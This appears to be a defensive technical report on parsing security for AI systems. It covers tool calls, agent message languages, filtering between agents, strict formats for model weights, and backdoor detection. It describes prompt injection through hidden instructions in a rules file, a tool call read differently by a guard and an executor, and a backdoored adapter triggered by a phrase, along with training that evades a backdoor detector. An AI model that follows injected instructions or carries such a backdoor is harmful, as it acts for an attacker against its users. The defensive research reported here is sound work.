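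Adding another prompt for each of these routes would repeat the history of Keras's safe mode. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project as a decision to run its code, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no passwords or keys.

### Model output as untrusted input

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) argues that structured output and tool use in language model applications belong to language-theoretic security. In structured output, a model writes data in a fixed form such as JSON for other software to read. In tool use, the model writes a command and the application runs it. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, told von Hippel and Miyazono that 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap.

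In both features, a program parses text that a model wrote. Anyone who can influence the model, for instance through a document it reads, can influence that text. Developers tend to write the parsers piecemeal and run them without isolating them from the rest of the application, so an attacker might use the model to deliver input that exploits a parser bug. Von Hippel and Miyazono also point out that many tools for structured output do not guarantee that the output has the requested form. Willard and Louf's stricter method lets the model write only text that a given stack machine accepts.

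Tool use adds a further problem, because a well-formed command can still do harm. Von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of a database tool that executes any SQL the model writes, instead of accepting only a small, safe part of the language, as Dejector does. Their example of a limit of 100 queries a second on a tool fits the theory less well. A grammar for queries cannot express this limit because no single query breaks it, so the application needs a counter.

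Von Hippel and Miyazono's example from configuration files is the "Rules File Backdoor", which Karliner described. It uses characters that a screen does not display, so a reviewer sees harmless text while the model reads extra instructions. They treat it as a kind of parser differential. They call the affected files MCP configuration files, but a rules file holds prose for the model and need not define any server. A program can easily find hidden characters and reject the file, but it cannot do the same for a visible instruction that the reviewer overlooked.

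The paper also includes a survey of five founders of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs, four had security concerns, and none let AI change running systems on its own. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the results anecdotal, and their argument does not depend on them. The founders came from Y Combinator's private network, which von Hippel could access through his own startup, so the survey is weak evidence about the industry.

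### CBCL, a language that agents can extend

Agents increasingly exchange messages, usually in ordinary prose or loosely defined JSON. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes a deterministic context-free language for these messages. Each message is a list in parentheses, such as `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`, and can contain other lists. The language has eight basic message types, including tell, ask and reply.

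Agents in different fields need different messages, so CBCL lets them define dialects. A dialect adds message types, each with a template that turns the new message into basic ones. In O'Connor's logistics example, a request to track a shipment becomes an ordinary "tell" message to the tracking service, with the package number and route filled in. A dialect definition is itself a CBCL message, so one agent can send it to another, which checks it against three rules before installing it.

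| Rule | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | A template cannot refer to itself, directly or through other templates | Expansion that never ends |
| Resource bounds | At most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters after expansion and one second of checking | Small messages that use up memory or time |
| Core preservation | A dialect cannot redefine the eight basic types | New meanings for messages that other agents rely on |

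CBCL keeps its language deterministic by requiring each dialect message to begin with the dialect's name. Its other rules would not be enough, because two deterministic context-free languages can combine into one that no deterministic stack machine recognizes. The machine would have to guess which of the two it was reading. The name requirement works only if no two dialects installed in an agent share a name.

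O'Connor proves 176 theorems in Lean. They show, among other things, that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar permits, that the recursion check finds every cycle, and that installing a valid dialect keeps the language in its class. The verified parser comes directly from the proofs. The faster version, meant for practical use, is a separate Rust program, and tests are the only evidence that it has the proved properties.

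Because of these restrictions, a template cannot add up the lines of an invoice, compute a checksum over other fields or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier question. Agents have to do these things in ordinary code outside CBCL.

O'Connor acknowledges that the language "guarantees syntactic safety but not semantic agreement", and that the proof does not cover how tools behave. Two agents can parse a message identically and still understand a term differently. Dialects can include worked examples, which reveal templates that expand incorrectly but do not reveal deeper misunderstandings.

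These limits weaken O'Connor's comparison with MCP. He places MCP in the recursively enumerable class because its tools can run arbitrary code, but he leaves tools out when he classifies CBCL. MCP messages are JSON, which a stack machine can parse, and a CBCL message could also start a tool that runs arbitrary code. He also argues that CBCL addresses a cause of prompt injection, since its parser always separates instructions from content. But a message such as the one to Bob contains a quoted sentence. If Bob is a language model, it will read that sentence, and the parser has no influence over what Bob does next.

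### Two readings of one tool call

When an agent calls a tool, the model usually writes the call as JSON, a guard decides whether to allow it, and an executor runs it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (November 2026) that the guard and the executor can read the same call differently. The guard then approves one action, the executor performs another, and the log records the approved one. In one of their tests, the guard approved cancelling a user's own airline reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's.

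The cause is the same looseness in JSON that affects safetensors headers. Of 55 pairs of parsers in use, 43 parsed at least one test input differently. Tool schemas are loose too. The schemas of all 5,778 tools that the researchers collected accepted undeclared fields.

The airline attack requires someone who can alter the call between the model and the tool, such as the operator of a compromised gateway. An attacker who can only write a document for the model to read has less control. Ten models the researchers tested did not reproduce the malformed structure in the call itself, but they did copy it into text that a tool might parse later.

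Several partial defences, including comparing the results of two parsers, failed against an attacker who knew about them. The defence that worked parses each call once, keeps only the fields in the approved schema and gives the executor that result instead of the original text. It stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs. Android's developers chose the same remedy for app packages.

### Restricting the language or accepting free text

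O'Connor argues that agents should communicate only in languages that a program can check, and calls natural language "fundamentally unsecurable" between agents that may be hostile. He argues that without such limits, no monitor can reliably determine what agents have agreed to do.

However, people use language models because the models can handle free text. Von Hippel and Miyazono, who want more formal checking, concede that developers adopt them because they succeed where other methods fail. An assistant that could read only CBCL could not summarize a web page or act on a customer's email.

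Parser security theory is of limited help with free-text messages between agents. If every string is valid, a machine with a single state can recognize the language, so free text is among the simplest languages in the Chomsky hierarchy. But that machine accepts every message, so it cannot filter out harmful ones. Whether a message does harm depends on the model, the rest of the conversation and the tools available, and a grammar describes none of these.

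Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, try a middle course for agents that negotiate with outside companies. Suppose a user's assistant is booking a trip and a hotel's agent sends it a message in prose. The system handles the message in three steps:

1. A language model converts it into fields from a fixed list, such as price per night, star rating and cancellation policy.
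2. An ordinary program checks each field against its type or its list of permitted values, and removes anything else.
3. The program replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", so that nobody can hide an instruction in a hotel's name.

The assistant receives only the result. A language model produced the list of fields, between 112 and 217 for each domain, by analyzing harmless conversations. A second filter makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant receives it, such as by replacing a home address with a region.

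The researchers tested the system with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, attacks that tried to manipulate its actions succeeded 60% of the time without the filters and 3% with them. The success rate of attempts to extract private data fell from 85% to 10%. In travel planning, conversion into fields alone reduced successful manipulation from 55% to 1%. The assistants' plans were mostly as good as before, and sometimes better.

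Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the system's security does not depend on the converting model, because the checking program catches its mistakes. The program does catch values that break the rules, but it accepts a false price in the right form, whether the hotel's agent lied or the converter misread the message. The system protects the assistant from instructions and persuasion, but not from false information.

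The method also needs a narrow task. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it cannot work for general-purpose applications such as a search assistant, whose purpose is to read text. A coding agent has the same problem, because it must read documentation, error messages and comments that strangers wrote, and no fixed list of fields could hold them all.

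## What a strict exchange format would check

Model weights are easier to check with a grammar than free text, which no fixed list of fields can hold. An adapter or weight file consists of numbers and a few facts about how they are arranged, so a program can check the whole file before using any of it. Each rule below addresses a failure in an existing format or loader.

| Rule | What went wrong without it |
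|---|---|
| The designers publish one grammar that a program can read | Python's three pickle modules disagreed about files with as few as one to five opcodes |
| Each model has exactly one valid encoding | Spare bytes and optional spaces give the same model many different files |
| Every integer has a maximum | False sizes in GGUF files wrapped around and led to small buffers |
| No name appears twice | JSON parsers chose different entries from the same safetensors header |
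| The file ends where its last tensor ends | An attacker hid a Windows program after the tensors in GGUF files |
| The loader checks the whole file before it uses any part | The pickle machine calls functions before it has read the rest of the file |
| No field names code, a path or a network address | Keras and Transformers ran code that a configuration named |

A grammar written only in prose can be read in different ways. In *Parsers*, a talk for DARPA, Wallach (2025) notes that the PDF standard is 984 pages long and that researchers in the SafeDocs programme found more than 100 ambiguities in it.

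The single-encoding rule can be stated exactly. Let s be the function that writes a message as bytes, and p the parser that reads it back. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) start from two equations in *VUPER*, a study of parsers for mobile networks. If p(s(a)) = a for every message a, the parser recovers whatever the writer wrote. If s(p(b)) = b for every byte string b that the parser accepts, each message has only one encoding, because two different strings with the same content cannot both equal the writer's output. Safetensors does not satisfy the second equation, because a header can end in any number of spaces. The extra spaces are mostly harmless, but a signature can fail after a program saves a file again without changing its content. Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, trace several prominent attacks to formats that allow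 more than one encoding of the same content.

Missing bounds are still common in new software. Wallach reports 37 previously unknown bugs in two protocols of Open5GS, an open-source program for running 5G networks. The bugs came from missing checks, such as not checking a field's length before copying it.

### A small adapter format, checked in full

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W has two matrices, A of shape 8 × 4,096 and B of shape 4,096 × 8. Each holds 32,768 numbers, or 65,536 bytes at 16 bits per number, so together they take up 131,072 bytes. The following 64-byte header, invented for illustration, contains all the configuration they need.

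| Bytes | Field | Type | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Signature of the format | Eight fixed bytes | The fixed bytes |
| 8–9 | Version | Integer, exactly 1 | 1 |
| 10–11 | Type of the numbers | Integer, exactly 1 (16-bit floating point) | 1 |
| 12–13 | Rank r | Integer from 1 to 256 | 8 |
| 14–15 | Strength α | Integer from 1 to 1,024 | 16 |
| 16–19 | Rows of W | Integer from 1 to 65,536 | 4,096 |
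| 20–23 | Columns of W | Integer from 1 to 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 24–27 | Position of W among the base model's tensors | Integer | 12 |
| 28–31 | Reserved | Zeros | Zeros |
| 32–63 | Checksum of the base model | 32 bytes | The base model's SHA-256 checksum |

The header contains no text, so it has no place for a function name, a file path or a chat template. It also omits the shapes of A and B, which follow from the rank and the size of W, and their offsets, because A always begins at byte 64 and B always follows it. ZIP records such facts twice, which is one reason ZIP parsers disagree.

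A recognizer for this format makes the following checks in order.

| Check | In the example | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The file has at least 64 bytes | 131,136 is enough | Files cut off inside the header |
| The signature, version and number type match | They do | Other formats, and versions the loader does not know |
| The rank is from 1 to 256 | 8 | A rank of zero, which would make the loader divide by zero in α/r, and absurdly large ranks |
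| The strength is from 1 to 1,024 | 16 | Values outside the published range |
| W has from 1 to 65,536 rows and columns | 4,096 of each | Empty matrices, and sizes that could overflow |
| The reserved bytes are zero | They are | Hidden data, and alternative encodings of the same adapter |
| The file's length is 64 + 2r × (rows + columns) | 64 + 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,136 | Missing numbers, and anything added after B |
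| Every number is finite | All 65,536 are | Infinity and NaN |
| The checksum matches the base model that the user has loaded | It does | Adapters for other models, or for a changed version of this one |
| Tensor 12 of the base model has the stated size | 4,096 × 4,096 | Matrices that do not fit the layer |

The bounds also prevent the size overflows that llama.cpp's developers had to fix repeatedly. The largest adapter that the header can describe needs 2 × 256 × (65,536 + 65,536) = 67,108,864 bytes, far below the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so no header can make the size calculation wrap around. The loader reserves memory only after the length check.

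The recognizer never downloads the base model. It checks the base model checksum in the adapter against the model the user has already chosen, so the adapter cannot direct the loader to another repository, as it could by naming a base model.

A real adapter changes many matrices, so the format could store a bounded count of them and repeat the fields for each one, in strictly increasing order of position. This order rules out duplicates and leaves only one way to write a given adapter.

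People often apply an adapter to a compressed copy of its base model, which would fail the checksum test. The designers would have to let publishers list several approved checksums or let users override that one check. Testing every number for infinity and NaN is fast for 131 kilobytes, but for a 56-gigabyte model it would mean reading the whole file before use, losing the benefit of loading tensors on demand. A format for large models could accept every bit pattern as a number and leave that test to the program that does the arithmetic. The header and length checks would still cover the file's whole structure.

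### Building the recognizer

A programmer could write these checks by hand in an afternoon, and in a memory-safe language such as Rust a mistake would rarely let an attacker take over the computer. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lists what Rust's safety guarantees don't cover: code marked "unsafe", wrong results, and errors that stop the program. The Kani tool examines these with a model checker, which covers every input within a set bound instead of trying examples. This method suits a fixed-length header well.

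Parser generators further reduce the amount of parsing code written by hand. Hammer, a C library from the LangSec community, lets programmers combine small parsers into larger ones, so that the code resembles the grammar. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* reports that Hammer works on single bits as well as bytes, and describes a Hammer parser for a power-grid control protocol that withstood fuzzing when other implementations did not, although fuzzing cannot prove a parser correct.

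DaeDaLus, from the company Galois, generates C++ or Haskell parsers from format descriptions written in its own language. These parsers can follow a table of offsets to data elsewhere in the file, which GGUF and ordinary safetensors files would need. Wallach says its users have written about 14,000 lines of descriptions for practical formats, including PDF.

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, generates C code and a proof. According to *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), the generated function is guaranteed to return "true" if and only if the buffer is long enough and its fields satisfy the specification. The function also reads only the bytes it was given and always finishes. The Ramananandro team has extended EverParse to CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. Their tool checks that a schema is unambiguous and has one encoding per message, then produces verified parsers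 in C and safe Rust. They found that the CBOR code was competitive with unverified libraries in speed and memory.

Developers can also write the parser inside a proof assistant and extract a program from it, as O'Connor did for CBCL. Zhou and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to do this for UPER, the compact encoding that 4G and 5G phones use. They then tested 11 other parsers, four of them commercial, against the extracted one and found 20 types of inconsistency. Their parser is about four times slower than C libraries, but this would hardly matter for model files, since the header is tiny and the loader need not pass the raw numbers through the parser. At the 2026 workshop, Joomy Korkut of Bloomberg presented Crane, which extracts Rocq programs to C++ for production use, according to LangSec.

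A proof covers only the properties in its specification. Zhou and colleagues deliberately do not require the parser to use up the whole input, because trailing bits do not change the decoded message. Trailing bytes are dangerous in model files, so a designer who adopted a verified parser would still have to add a length check.

Writing the specification also takes work. *3DGen* (2024), which uses AI to draft EverParse specifications, cites an earlier project in which about 5,000 lines took 18 months, and warns that people still have to audit the result. AI has since greatly reduced the work that the proofs require. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of the automated solvers that such proofs rely on. The paper concludes that people must still trust mainly compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and should now concentrate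 on the specifications. The adapter header has ten fields, so a reviewer could read its whole specification in a few minutes.

Nobody appears to have published a verified parser for safetensors, GGUF or any other format for model weights. The closest work is SentinelOps-CI's *Model Asset Guard*, which has Lean specifications for checksums, rounding errors in compressed weights, and tokenizers, and a separate Rust program that does the checking at run time. A blog post, *Verified Security Gates* (2026), proposes that a loader open a model only if a Lean proof shows that the data fits a schema. For a format as simple as the adapter, a proof for each file seems unnecessary, because a recognizer that has been proved correct once can check every file directly.

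The gap looks easy to close. Safetensors' auditors recommended replacing its JSON header with a binary one, and verified code for CBOR, a binary format, already exists in C and Rust. A schema, a length check and agreement among the projects that read these files are still missing.

### Signatures, sandboxes and rebuilt files

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact bytes. It protects against tampering on a mirror site, and against a hijacked hub account if the publisher keeps the key elsewhere. It does not show that the file is harmless, since a correctly signed pickle runs code like any other. The user also has to get the publisher's real key from a source the attacker does not control.

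Signing can also make a format more complicated. *CryptoTensors* signs a safetensors header and stores the signature inside it. A loader must therefore parse the header before verifying it, then reconstruct the text the publisher signed, which is reliable only if that text has a single encoding. The signed header includes an authentication tag for each encrypted tensor, but a publisher can leave some tensors unencrypted, and those seem to have no such protection. Besides its access programs, the header can contain web addresses for fetching keys, so the file again specifies what the loader should run or contact. A signature over the whole file, stored separately, avoids all of these problems.

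Sandboxed loading limits what harmful code can reach. *tensor-man* (Margaritelli, 2024) describes a tool that signs and verifies model files and opens PyTorch files in a container with no network connection. Isolation helps against undiscovered flaws, including those in a recognizer. But it protects only what is outside the sandbox, so it did little for the conversion service that kept its access token inside. Protection also ends when the model leaves the sandbox for real use.

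File reconstruction loads a suspect file under restrictions and writes a new one from what could be loaded. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) describes such a tool for pickle. The tool judges each call by the function and its arguments, skips forbidden calls and continues, and can save the result as safetensors. In testing, it loaded all 129 harmless models and blocked the attacks in all 61 malicious files from the MalHug collection. It also recovered an object from 19 of the 61 malicious files, while two older restricted loaders recovered none.

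These results are encouraging but limited. Most MalHug files call well-known dangerous functions, so the test is weak evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that the rules need constant upkeep. They checked whether files loaded after cleaning, but not whether the recovered models still worked. Reconstruction is most useful for migrating models from old formats. It adds nothing to a strict format, because the recognizer has already rejected any file with something to remove.

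### New architectures and old files

A strict format constrains research. Casey and colleagues observe that safetensors greatly limits what developers can save, which may deter some from using it, and new kinds of layers will still need new code.

A format can keep code separate from weights by having the configuration select an architecture from a published list. The code then arrives as ordinary software, with its own versions, reviewers and updates. A new architecture has to wait for a new release of the list. Few repositories contain custom code, so the wait would affect few publishers, although they include some of the most interesting ones. People who cannot wait can run custom code on an isolated machine.

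Pickle files will exist for many years, but a hub can convert most weight files once, using a restricted loader in a disposable environment, and then offer the strict version by default. Some files will fail to convert because they use functions that the restricted loader blocks. Those files need their original library, through a separate command that clearly warns users of the risk.

Files from future versions of a format are harder to check, because strict rules conflict with forward compatibility. The control protocol for 5G has about 2,500 message types and more than 500 markers where a later release may add fields. An older phone skips unknown fields and loses them if it writes the message out again, so s(p(b)) no longer equals b. Zhou and colleagues keep the strict equation for messages without unknown fields. For the others, they prove only that the phone can encode the message again,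 not that the result matches the original.

Model formats can be stricter than phone network protocols because someone who downloads a model can usually update the loader, whereas a network operator can't update every phone at once. A publisher can also offer the file in two versions. Skipping unknown fields would bring back a parser differential, since a new loader might act on a field that an older scanner ignored. The adapter recognizer therefore rejects any version it does not support.

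### A valid file with a hidden behaviour

The 65,536 numbers in the example adapter could make the base model behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears, and the file would still pass every check in the table. A signature would confirm who published it, loading it in a sandbox would reveal nothing unusual, and reconstruction would copy the numbers accurately.

Testing cannot rule out such a backdoor either. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token phrases, which is too many to try, and bad behavior has no formal definition to test against. Rice's theorem is not strictly the obstacle, because a model that reads a limited amount of text has finitely many inputs.

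Reading the weights may help more than running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks the whole vocabulary from a fine-tuned model's weights. Computing it doesn't require running the model or knowing whether it has a backdoor. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in the small models SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The researchers fixed the rule before they built the triggers for this test, which makes the result more convincing.

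An attacker who knows the method can weaken it. The paper also tested eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat the statistic. In each, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights but no longer ranked first overall, so a defender would not know which place to rely on. Success on two small models also does not show that the method works on models hundreds of times larger.

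This kind of check is a statistical judgement that can produce false positives and false negatives, so it does not belong in a recognizer that must give the same answer everywhere. A strict adapter format can still help the auditor. It fixes the base model by checksum and contains every number that the publisher changed, so the auditor examines 65,536 numbers instead of billions. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) takes up the same idea, using a language model as the auditor and giving it a one-page summary of the weight change as evidence.
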